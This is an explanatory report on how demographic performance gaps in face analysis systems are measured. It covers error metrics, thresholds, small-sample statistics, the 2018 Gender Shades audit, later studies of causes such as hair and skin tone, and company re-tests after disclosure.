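# Demographic bias in AI systems: how performance gaps are measured, what audits have found, and what follows for public decisions

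## How errors are counted group by group

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems make more errors for some demographic groups than for others. Researchers usually call this demographic bias and measure it as a performance gap, which is the difference in a system's error rate between groups, stated in percentage points or as a ratio. The evidence comes largely from audits, which are structured tests of a system's behaviour, often run by outsiders without access to its code or training data. Many audits use a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled test cases for scoring any system. The results matter because public bodies act on the output of these systems. UK police ran 252,798 searches of stored face images in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

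Face analysis has the longest record of such testing, and most of the vocabulary comes from it.

### Four tasks and their errors

Software can do four different things with a face, and an error means something different in each.

Detection is finding out whether an image contains a face, and where. The software can miss a face or report one where there is none. It can also find a face but fail to extract the features it needs, and testers disagree about how to count that. Ngan and Grother (2015), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), left such failures out of their accuracy figures. One algorithm scored 90.8% but gave no answer for about 15.5% of the images. If those count as errors, its accuracy drops to about 77%. In *Facial Recognition Technologies*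 (2025), a test of the Cognitec software used to search the Police National Database, Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) instead counted a failed extraction as a search that returned nobody.

Classification assigns a face to a category. Gender classification, the best-studied case, labels a face male or female, and an error is a wrong label. A yes-or-no decision like this has four possible results. A true positive is a correct yes, a true negative is a correct no, a false positive is a yes that should have been a no, and a false negative is a no that should have been a yes. The choice of which gender label counts as "yes" is arbitrary, so Ngan and Grother report accuracy separately for women and men, dividing the number of correctly labelled images of each group by the total number of images of that group.

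Verification, or 1:1 matching, checks whether two images show the same person, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with their passport photograph. The software turns each face into a numerical template, computes a similarity score for the pair, and reports a match if the score exceeds the match threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

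Identification, or 1:N search, compares one submitted face, the probe image, with a whole database and returns a list of candidates. Rates are calculated per search rather than per pair of images. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return a candidate above the threshold. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person.

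The error rates of the two tasks are mathematically related. If a search amounts to N separate comparisons, each with false match rate f, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, about 9.5% of searches against a database of 10,000 people produce at least one false match, and about 63% do against a database of 100,000. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the institute's running record of demographic effects in face recognition, cautions that some search algorithms do not work this way, so testers have to measure those algorithms' searches directly.

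### The threshold and the denominator

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. No threshold removes both kinds of error unless the scores of matching and non-matching pairs separate completely. In the Cognitec test, a threshold of 0.90 produced no false positives and found the right person in 91.9% of the searches for people who were in the database. At 0.70, the software found the right person in 99.8% of those searches, but it also returned someone in 32.6% of the searches for people who were not in the database. An error rate therefore means little without its threshold. A threshold for one product can't be applied to another, because each algorithm has its own scale.

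To compare groups, NIST sets one threshold per algorithm to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, then computes each group's rate at that threshold. It pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. This makes the test harder and more informative, because an old man and a young woman are easy to tell apart. Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2012), in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, found that measured accuracy differed substantially with the race of the non-matching faces.

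The denominator also needs care. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003%. That rate divides the ten wrong alerts by the number of faces scanned, which must have been over three million. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives about 0.5%. An officer who has just received an alert needs the larger figure, because the smaller one measures the risk to a passer-by.

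### What an average can hide

Suppose a gender classifier is tested on 1,000 faces, with these invented results:

| Group | Faces | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Darker-skinned men | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Darker-skinned women | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 31 | 3.1% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 96.9% overall accuracy. Splitting the results by gender gives error rates of 1.6% for men and 6.7% for women, and splitting them by skin type gives 1.3% for lighter-skinned people and 8.4% for darker-skinned people. Both splits show a problem, but the rates are far below the 30% for darker-skinned women because the averages also include lighter-skinned women or darker-skinned men, who have lower error rates. Darker-skinned women are an intersectional subgroup, meaning one defined by two or more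 attributes at once, and only a table that combines those attributes shows their error rate. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) argued for reporting results this way.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of groups in the benchmark. With 250 faces from each group and the same four error rates, it would fall to 91%, even though the classifier would be no worse.

The gap between groups can be stated as a difference or as a ratio. In the table, accuracy is 99% for lighter-skinned men and 97% for darker-skinned men, a seemingly small difference of two percentage points, but the error rate is three times as high for darker-skinned men. The contrast between the two measures grows as errors become rarer. False match rates of 0.001% in one group and 0.01% in another differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the second is ten times the first. When the search covers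 a database of 10,000 people from the same group as the probe, the formula above gives rates of 9.5% and 63%. The ratio then falls to under seven, while the difference rises to more than fifty percentage points.

Ratios become unstable when the lower rate is close to zero. At a threshold of 0.80, NPL measured a false positive identification rate of 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a difference of 9.5 points and a ratio of about 25. The rate for white people was 0.04%, with an equally large standard error. The overall rate for Black people, 5.5%, was about 138 times as high, but the true ratio might be nearer 50, or far higher. NIST publishes several summaries for each algorithm, including the highest group rate divided by the lowest, and the highest divided by the geometric mean of all groups' rates, which depends less on one very low value. The two raw rates are the most useful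 to report, because readers can calculate both the difference and the ratio from them.

### Small groups and clean results

A measured error rate is an estimate from a sample, and smaller samples give less precise estimates. For n independent cases and an error rate p, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. In the invented table, the 30% error rate for darker-skinned women comes from 50 faces and has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 43%. Dividing the sample by more attributes makes the estimates less precise because each group has fewer cases.

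When a test finds no errors, that formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. The usual remedy is the rule of three: if none of n cases shows an error, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, who worried that doctors would call an operation safe because nothing had gone wrong yet. The rule gives a cautious upper bound, not a best estimate, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it in later calculations can backfire. They prefer to use whatever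 else is known about the likely rate.

NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, at a suitable threshold, the face-matching system gave no false positives in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. The rule would put the true rate below 0.08%, but ISO/IEC (2006), an international standard for biometric testing, lists the rule under the assumption that cases are independent. The probe images came from only 401 people, and several photographs of one face are not independent. Counting each person once raises the upper limit to about 0.75%, and to 5% for the 60 Black women in the test. That is the strictest way of counting, and the right answer lies between the two. The Cognitec test, run on the same people, helps to place it, because NPL reports a standard error of 0.5 points for the overall false positive rate, and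 independent searches would have given about 0.26.

Testers also ask whether a gap is statistically significant, meaning that a gap so large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the groups did not differ. Someone who compares twenty pairs of groups should expect about one false alarm. A gap that is not significant may still be real. At a lower threshold, the Idemia algorithm's false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men, yet the variation across the six groups of ethnicity and gender fell just short of significance. NPL's criteria allow a system to count as equitable when the variation is not significant. A test with fewer people is easier to pass on that criterion alone, although NPL points out that using fewer people would have weakened its own test.

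### Accuracy, treatment and outcome

"Bias" can refer to three different findings, and a system may show one without the others.

The performance gap described so far is unequal accuracy, which means the system is wrong more often about one group than about others. To measure it, the auditor has to know the right answer in every case, which is feasible with faces and recorded speech.

Unequal treatment means the system responds differently to cases that are identical except for a demographic signal. An auditor might submit the same job application twice, once under a name common among white Americans and once under a name common among Black Americans, and compare the two scores. This method, called a paired test, does not require a right answer, so it is useful for language models, whose tasks may not have one.

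Outcomes are unequal when people in one group are flagged, refused or investigated more often than people in another. This can happen even when a tool is equally accurate for both groups. Suppose that in each group a tool wrongly flags 10% of the people it should leave alone and misses 10% of those it should catch. If the base rate, the share of people for whom the predicted outcome occurs, is 10% in the first group and 30% in the second, the tool will flag 18% of the first group and 34% of the second. Whether that is unfair is a separate question, and when base rates differ, some definitions of fairness cannot all be met at once.

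Outcomes also depend on how people use a system. NPL looked at who appears as the top candidate when the Cognitec software searches, with no threshold, for somebody who is not in the database. If the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the census population, Black men would make up 5% of those wrong candidates. If the mix followed police arrest figures instead, the share would be 10%, with the same software and database. NPL concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

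### What tests had found before 2018

Performance gaps in face recognition were recorded long before they became a public controversy. Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, trace the first such finding to NIST's 2002 vendor test, in which commercial algorithms had more trouble recognising women than men and, in general, younger people than older ones. In the 2006 test, East Asian algorithms did better on Asian faces and Western algorithms did better on white faces, which suggested that training data might be a cause.

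Klare and colleagues tried to separate the effect of training from other causes. They ran six algorithms on 102,942 mug shots from a Florida sheriff's office, two per person: three commercial products, two that use fixed image features and learn nothing from data, and one that they could retrain themselves. All three commercial products did worst on women, on Black people and on those aged 18 to 30. With the false match rate held at 0.1% for each group, one of them recognised 94.4% of men and 89.5% of women, and 94.4% of white people and 88.7% of Black people. Because the false match rate was the same for each group, the whole gap appears as missed matches. If a police force uses one threshold for everybody, much of the gap may appear as false matches instead.

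The two algorithms without training did worst on the same groups, so Klare and colleagues inferred that these faces are inherently harder to match. They suggested make-up as a possible reason for women. The inference is weakened by the fact that engineers chose those algorithms' fixed features too, and NIST notes that poor lighting of dark skin can by itself raise the number of missed matches. Training did make some difference. The retrainable algorithm scored nearly two points higher on Black faces when trained only on Black faces than when trained on a balanced set, but training only on women brought no gain for women.

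Ngan and Grother's 2015 report measured gender classification errors group by group, as earlier tests had done for matching, but on a far larger scale. They ran nine algorithms, from five companies and one university, on 951,766 visa photographs and mug shots. All nine were less accurate on women, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. The best, from the Japanese company NEC, labelled 97.5% of men and 95.6% of women correctly. The gap widened with age. On visa photographs, NEC's accuracy for women fell from 97.3% among those in their twenties to 82.5% among those in their eighties, and the weakest algorithm labelled fewer than half of the oldest women correctly.

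Ngan and Grother also compared accuracy across fourteen nationalities, as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. Most algorithms were least accurate on people from Taiwan and Japan, where they mislabelled men more often than women. Buolamwini and Gebru later pointed out that none of the fourteen places was in Africa or the Caribbean. Ngan and Grother's test, the largest of gender classifiers published up to that time, had no separate figure for Black women.

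## The 2018 Gender Shades audit of three commercial gender classifiers

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research published *Gender Shades*, an audit of gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered to software developers. The three products mislabelled between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study grew out of Buolamwini's 2017 MIT thesis, which reports the same kind of test in more detail but has slightly different figures because it used an earlier set of labels.

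### Why skin type and not race

Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type because racial categories are a poor guide to how people look in images. Americans who identify as Black have skin of many shades, so a benchmark of lighter-skinned Black people would reveal little about how well software works on darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Nationality, which Ngan and Grother had used, has similar weaknesses. According to the thesis, a country such as Brazil has no single ethnicity, and the people who obtain a US visa may not look like the rest of their country. Skin type also directly affects image quality, because default camera settings favour light skin. Software works poorly on badly exposed faces.

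Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Its six types describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. They acknowledged that the scale is skewed towards light skin, because three of the types can apply to people seen as white, which leaves three coarse types for most of the world.

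Gender Shades merged skin types I to III into a "lighter" group and types IV to VI into a "darker" group. This limited the effect of labelling mistakes, which were likely because the labellers worked from photographs, without the questionnaire or light-measuring instrument that a proper assessment requires. A type VI face labelled as type V stays in the darker group, and only a mistake that crosses the border between III and IV changes a face's group.

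### The parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru first labelled the faces in two existing benchmarks by skin type. IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015, was supposed to be geographically diverse, yet 79.6% of its 500 public figures had lighter skin and only 22 were darker-skinned women. A classifier that mislabelled all 22 and nobody else would still be 95.6% accurate. In Adience, a benchmark for gender and age classification, 86.2% of subjects had lighter skin and 7.4% were darker-skinned women.

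Gender Shades introduced a new benchmark, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, built from the official portraits of 1,270 members of six national parliaments. Parliamentarians are public figures, and governments post their photographs under permissive licences. The countries were chosen using a world ranking of women's share of parliamentary seats. Rwanda came first, the Nordic countries ranked high, and Senegal and South Africa were the next African countries on the list.

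| Parliament | People | Women | Darker-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 437 | 41.4% | 79.2% |
| Senegal | 149 | 43.0% | 100% |
| Rwanda | 75 | 60.0% | 100% |
| Sweden | 349 | 46.7% | 4.9% |
| Finland | 197 | 42.6% | 1.0% |
| Iceland | 63 | 47.6% | 0% |
| All | 1,270 | 44.6% | 46.4% |

Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each face for gender and skin type, and a surgical dermatologist, Helen Raynham, then gave the definitive skin type. Few people in the darker group were near the border with the lighter group. The thesis labels 54 people as type IV and 542 as type V or VI.

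The gender labels were based on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They therefore reflect how parliamentarians present in public, which may differ from how they identify. The products classified faces only as "male" or "female", and none of the companies explained whether these meant biological sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru called this view of gender reductionist, but they had to use the same two categories to score the products.

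### Three products and their errors

Gender Shades tested the three classifiers in April and May 2017. Microsoft's Face API and IBM's Watson Visual Recognition came from large companies with a big market share. Google had no public gender classifier at the time. The audit also included Face++ to test whether a product from China would have different weaknesses, as East Asian algorithms had in the 2006 face-matching test. The benchmark was not well suited to that question because it included no members of Asian parliaments.

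Buolamwini and Gebru audited the classifiers from outside the companies, so they could only submit photographs and see the results. The companies' documentation did not describe the training data or report accuracy on any existing gender benchmark. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, so outsiders could not see how close a decision had been or try another threshold. IBM also returned a confidence score, which was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women.

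These are the error rates, with group sizes worked out from the published percentages:

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% (probably 9.8%) | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

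Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but accounted for between 61.0% and 72.4% of the errors, depending on the product. Lighter-skinned men made up 30.3% of the benchmark and accounted for at most 2.4% of the errors. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned people as a whole, yet it was almost perfect on darker-skinned men.

Sampling error cannot explain gaps of this size. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women, the lowest of the three at 20.8%, has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Its classifier made no errors on the 385 lighter-skinned men, so by the rule of three its true error rate for that group is probably below 0.8%. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was more than a hundred times its rate for lighter-skinned men, but that ratio is imprecise because its classifier mislabelled only one lighter-skinned man.

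### Two slips in the published table

*Gender Shades* tabulates a positive predictive value (PPV) and a true positive rate (TPR) for every group, and calculates the error rate as 1 − PPV. This looks like a serious mistake. PPV, also known as precision, normally means the share of faces labelled female that are women, so 1 − PPV is not the share of women whom the software mislabels.

A recalculation suggests that the PPV and TPR headings were swapped. The benchmark has about 566 women and 704 men, and Microsoft's "PPV" is 89.3% for women and 97.4% for men. If these are the shares of each group that the software labelled correctly, it labelled 505 women and 686 men correctly, 61 women as male and 18 men as female. Of the 523 faces it labelled female, 505 were women, a precision of 96.6%. Of the 747 it labelled male, 686 were men, a precision of 91.8%. The column headed TPR contains nearly the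 same numbers, 96.5% and 91.7%.

The South African results confirm that the column headed TPR (true positive rate) contains precision. It lists 84.2% for Microsoft on darker-skinned men, but Buolamwini and Gebru write that the product made no errors on men in that country's parliament, which would make the true positive rate 100%. The 84.2% makes sense only as precision, meaning that some of the darker-skinned faces the software classified as male belonged to women. The error rates still stand because Buolamwini and Gebru calculated them from the correct numbers, which were under the wrong heading.

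The table's 6.0% error rate for Face++ on lighter-skinned women seems to be wrong. The table also lists error rates of 4.7% for all lighter-skinned people, which is about 32 errors, and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, which is 3 errors. That leaves 29 errors among 296 women, or 9.8%, close to the 9.9% in the thesis. The correction raises Face++'s error rate on lighter-skinned women but doesn't change the main finding.

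### Portraits, countries and the South African check

Skin type and country are closely linked in this benchmark. About 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments, and the European portraits tended to be sharper, with less variation in pose. The software might therefore have been failing because of the photographs rather than skin type. Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that two possible causes occur together, so their effects cannot be separated by a comparison.

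South Africa offered a way to separate them. Its portraits matched the European ones in resolution and had the most consistent pose and lighting of the six sets, and its parliament had the widest range of skin types. The error rates there were as follows:

| South African group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 154 | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 192 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
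| Lighter-skinned women | 27 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The pattern remained, so differences between the parliaments' photographs cannot fully explain it. The comparison among women includes only 27 lighter-skinned members, and even with no errors on 27 people, the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. Still, if Microsoft's software had been as error-prone on them as on the darker-skinned women, the chance of it labeling all 27 correctly would have been less than one in a thousand.

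Using one parliament keeps the photography constant, but hairstyle, facial structure and dress may still vary with skin type. The thesis contains a hint that these differences affect accuracy. Face++ and Microsoft correctly classified all 15 darker-skinned women in European parliaments, whereas Face++ mislabelled about 36% of the darker-skinned women in African parliaments. Fifteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, and "darker" covers types IV to VI, so the two groups may also have differed in skin type.

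Official portraits are also easier to classify than most photographs, since the sitters face the camera in good light. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday images, and recent work partly supports them. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, trained two standard image classifiers on three public collections of faces, then split the results by race and age together with lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. Overall accuracy in gender classification was between 92% and 99%, but accuracy for the worst subgroup was as much as 26 percentage points below the average. That gap is probably exaggerated, because the lowest score among many small groups is likely to be low partly by chance. The subgroup may have had only 44 images, since 29 correct answers out of 44 would give its accuracy of 65.91%. Aslam and colleagues also tried six other ways of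 training the classifiers. Several helped the worst subgroup on one collection, but none worked best everywhere.

### Labelling skin tone after Fitzpatrick

Researchers have since moved away from the Fitzpatrick scale. Thomas Fitzpatrick created it to analyse sunburn (*Skin Deep*, 2023) and, according to *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), originally developed it for white people's skin. It classifies skin by its reaction to sunlight, which a photograph does not show. The computer-vision benchmark *FACET* (2023) does not use the scale because it has too little variety among darker tones and earlier research had found it unreliable for labelling images.

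One alternative is to calculate skin tone from the image itself. The individual typology angle uses a colour system in which L* stands for lightness and b* for the balance between yellow and blue:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A higher angle means lighter skin. With b* at 15, a lightness of 65 gives 45 degrees and a lightness of 35 gives −45. The formula has no term for the balance between red and green, so two people whose skin differs only in redness get the same angle. It also doesn't correct for the lighting in the photograph.

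The most widely adopted successor is the Monk Skin Tone scale, which Google Research released in 2022. It has ten tones, and annotators often disagree about which one best matches the person they see. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), one annotator labelled all 3,564 people in a collection of 42,313 images, and two others independently labelled 1,000 of them, 100 from each tone. Pairs of annotators chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone of each other 88% of the time, compared with 10% and 28% for random guessing. Lighting causes much of the difficulty, since a person with the darkest tone can look like tone 3 under strong light.

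No obvious authority can settle such disagreements. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) treated the judgements of the scale's creator, Ellis Monk, as correct. *FACET* instead keeps the disagreement. Three annotators may each choose several tones, and the benchmark stores all their choices.

These findings weaken *Gender Shades* less than they first appear to. Most disagreements are between neighbouring tones, so a comparison of two broad groups from opposite ends of the range can still be reliable. Measuring a separate error rate for each of the ten tones would be harder, because the labels would be uncertain and each group would have far fewer faces.

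### What causes the errors

Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that dark skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. They did not claim that dark skin itself causes the errors. Later summaries often simplify this explanation. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), for example, describes the failure as "rooted in training data imbalance and evaluation practices". The audit could not establish this, because the companies did not disclose their training data.

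The most direct test changes a person's skin tone and leaves everything else alone. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM Research ran this test in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), using a close copy of the parliamentary benchmark and the version of IBM's classifier on sale in August 2018. That version correctly classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. They found that light and dark skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness rather than hue, so they could lighten or darken a face by changing only its brightness. They tried a simple shift in brightness and a slower, more natural-looking method that matches a face's whole range of brightness to that of another face.

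Most scores barely changed. Lightening the skin of the 212 darker-skinned women corrected the label for only five of them with the simple method and nine with the more realistic one. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the simple method and two with the more realistic one. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That is fair for the women as a whole, but nine corrections are about a quarter of the labels that the classifier had got wrong. With the more realistic method, scores also shifted slightly on average in the expected direction, by more than chance would easily explain. Skin tone therefore seems to be a minor cause of the errors.

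Hair looked more promising. Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that 29 of 33 misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair, and they sorted all the women by hair length:

| IBM classifier, share labelled correctly | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

The researchers classified 72% of the darker-skinned women and 46% of the lighter-skinned women as having short hair, so hair length may explain part of the accuracy gap between the two groups. But a gap of 15 points remains among women with short hair, and one of 7.5 points among women with long hair. These sizes are rough, because the figures imply about 95% accuracy for lighter-skinned women overall, while the same researchers report 98.5%.

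They then trained new classifiers on faces cropped so tightly that no hair was visible. The gap persisted. In one version, the classifier was right about 66% of darker-skinned women, 81% of lighter-skinned women and more than 90% of men. They took this as evidence that hair is not the main cause either. The result shows that a gap can arise without hair, but IBM's product was a different classifier that received images with hair and may well have relied on it.

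Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, attributed a larger role to hair. All four researchers were affiliated with Amazon Web Services. They used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces. The faces in each set differed in skin tone, hair length and apparent gender but were otherwise as alike as possible. Paid annotators judged every image, and the researchers treated these judgments, rather than the attributes the generator was set to produce, as the correct answers. After discarding unrealistic and ambiguous images, and those of children and teenagers, they had 5,335 faces.

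Balakrishnan and colleagues ran two classifiers of their own on these faces. On real parliamentary portraits, both did much worse on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the matched artificial faces, that pattern disappeared. In a statistical model of the errors, gender, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age had clear effects, while skin tone had a negligible one. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that earlier observers drew the wrong conclusion from the portraits because almost no lighter-skinned women in them had short hair. Muthukumar and colleagues had counted 46% with short hair, so the two groups evidently judged hair length differently.

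The generator tended to add beards when it lengthened men's hair, and earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. The earrings matter most because nobody had labelled them and a classifier could use them as a clue, which would hide a real weakness on darker-skinned women. The generator had also learned from mostly white faces, so its darker-skinned faces may keep features that are more common among white people. In that case, the experiment isolates skin tone well but provides little evidence of how the software treats actual Black women.

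Facial structure is the remaining possible explanation. Muthukumar and colleagues searched each image for the smallest set of features sufficient to produce a given label. For women these were usually the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up, and for men the nose and forehead. The classifier they examined was trained on photographs of celebrities, who wear more make-up than most people. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) reports unequal accuracy across several algorithms, so a fault in any one of them is an unlikely explanation. It also reports that Black women's facial landmarks were more similar to those of Black men than to those of other women, and suggests this as a potential cause. Both results are only suggestive, because neither study changed the shape of a face to see whether the label changed.

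The exact cause of an error makes little difference to the person misclassified. If software calls a darker-skinned woman a man because her hair is short, the label is still wrong, and this error will be more frequent in any group where short hair is common among women. But engineers need to know the cause to choose a remedy. The results on the parliamentary portraits suggest adding more darker-skinned women to the training data, while Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of every race.

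The findings extend only partly beyond gender classification. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) names hairstyle as one of the main reasons for women's higher error rates in face matching too. But it also cites research in which images that a gender classifier had misclassified were more likely than others to cause a missed match and less likely to cause a false one. The *Gender Shades* error rates therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a police search will point to an innocent person.

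Training data influences the result, but roughly equal numbers of two groups do not guarantee equal accuracy. The thesis included a freely available academic classifier associated with the Adience collection, in which lighter-skinned women slightly outnumber lighter-skinned men. The classifier mislabelled 31.3% of the lighter-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men.

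Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, trained identical classifiers on three collections of faces: UTKFace, FairFace, and a new one of their own, BalancedFace, which evens out the numbers in each combination of age, race and gender. The shares labelled correctly were:

| Group | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
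| Black women | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| Black men | 92.5% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| White women | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| White men | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

The gap between white and Black women shrank from 28 points to about 6, which Bahiru and colleagues present as a success for better data. Their design cannot show that training caused the whole reduction, because each dataset also supplied its own test images. Average accuracy across Black women and men changed little, from 73.8% with UTKFace to 72.8% with BalancedFace. The classifier trained on UTKFace too often labeled Black faces male. The balanced data largely corrected that tendency, but errors for Black men rose by about as much as errors for Black women fell.

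## Re-tests, company replies and the withdrawal of gender labels

On 19 December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ a version of *Gender Shades* that named no company. The names became public about seven weeks later, on 9 February 2018, when the New York Times reported the findings and linked to the full paper. Two weeks later Buolamwini presented the audit at an academic conference, along with results for a new version of IBM's classifier.

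Buolamwini then repeated the test with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an undergraduate at the University of Toronto. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) call their procedure "coordinated bias disclosure" and model it on how computer security researchers report flaws. A security researcher tells the manufacturer about a flaw privately, gives it a fixed period to check and fix the flaw, and then publishes the flaw with any fix. Private notice makes a hostile reaction less likely, and the publication date stops the company from ignoring the problem. An outside auditor of AI products also faces hostile reactions and the problem of being ignored, and may breach a product's terms of service or the US law against computer misuse. Buolamwini and Gebru reduced that legal risk by using the classifiers as any paying software developer would.

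The analogy with security is imperfect, because security researchers initially keep a vulnerability secret to stop attackers from exploiting it, whereas secrecy about a gender classifier's error rate protects only the company. The delay is still useful because it lets the company check the finding before responding publicly. Raji and Buolamwini also see an advantage in naming several competitors at once, since a company that does nothing will look worse than rivals that respond.

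### The August 2018 re-test

By the summer of 2018 all three companies had released new versions. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190, apparently counting from the December notice. On 21 August, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same parliamentary portraits through the new versions and two products that *Gender Shades* had not covered. They chose Amazon's Rekognition because police forces were using it, and Kairos because its founder had responded publicly to the first audit.

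| Company | Gap between best and worst subgroup, 2017 | Gap, 2018 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.52 points | 1.52% | about 0.5% |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | about 4.1% | about 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.71 points | 16.97% | about 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 points | 22.50% | 6.60% |
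| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 points | 31.37% | 8.66% |

(The approximate figures come from subtracting the published improvements from the 2017 rates.)

All five products still did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men, but the three companies from the first audit had narrowed the gap. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while their rates for lighter-skinned men, already close to zero, fell by at most 0.3. None of the three companies' products became less accurate overall.

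IBM tested its own product on a copy of the benchmark it had built and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only answers in which the classifier's confidence was above 99%, while Raji and Buolamwini accepted whichever label had the higher score. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence scores for darker-skinned women had ranged down to about 75%, so a 99% cut-off probably excludes many of the difficult faces. When Muthukumar and colleagues counted every face, IBM's error rate was 17.5%, close to Raji and Buolamwini's result.

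### Whether naming the companies caused the improvement

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the first audit pushed the companies it named to act, because those companies improved greatly while Amazon and Kairos lagged behind. A proper comparison would measure each product before and after the publicity, but Amazon's and Kairos's products were measured only afterwards. Their overall error rates in 2018 resemble those of the three named companies in 2017. This is what one would expect if they had not improved, but they may have improved from even higher error rates.

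By IBM's account, it began work on its new model well before the December notice. In February 2018 MIT News quoted IBM's Ruchir Puri as saying that the company had been working on the model for eight to nine months, which puts the start in about May or June 2017, and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". But Puri added that IBM had set out to address the questions Buolamwini raised, and had used her benchmark to do so. A year later, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019), IBM said that its "fruitful relationship" with her had informed a new database of a million faces.

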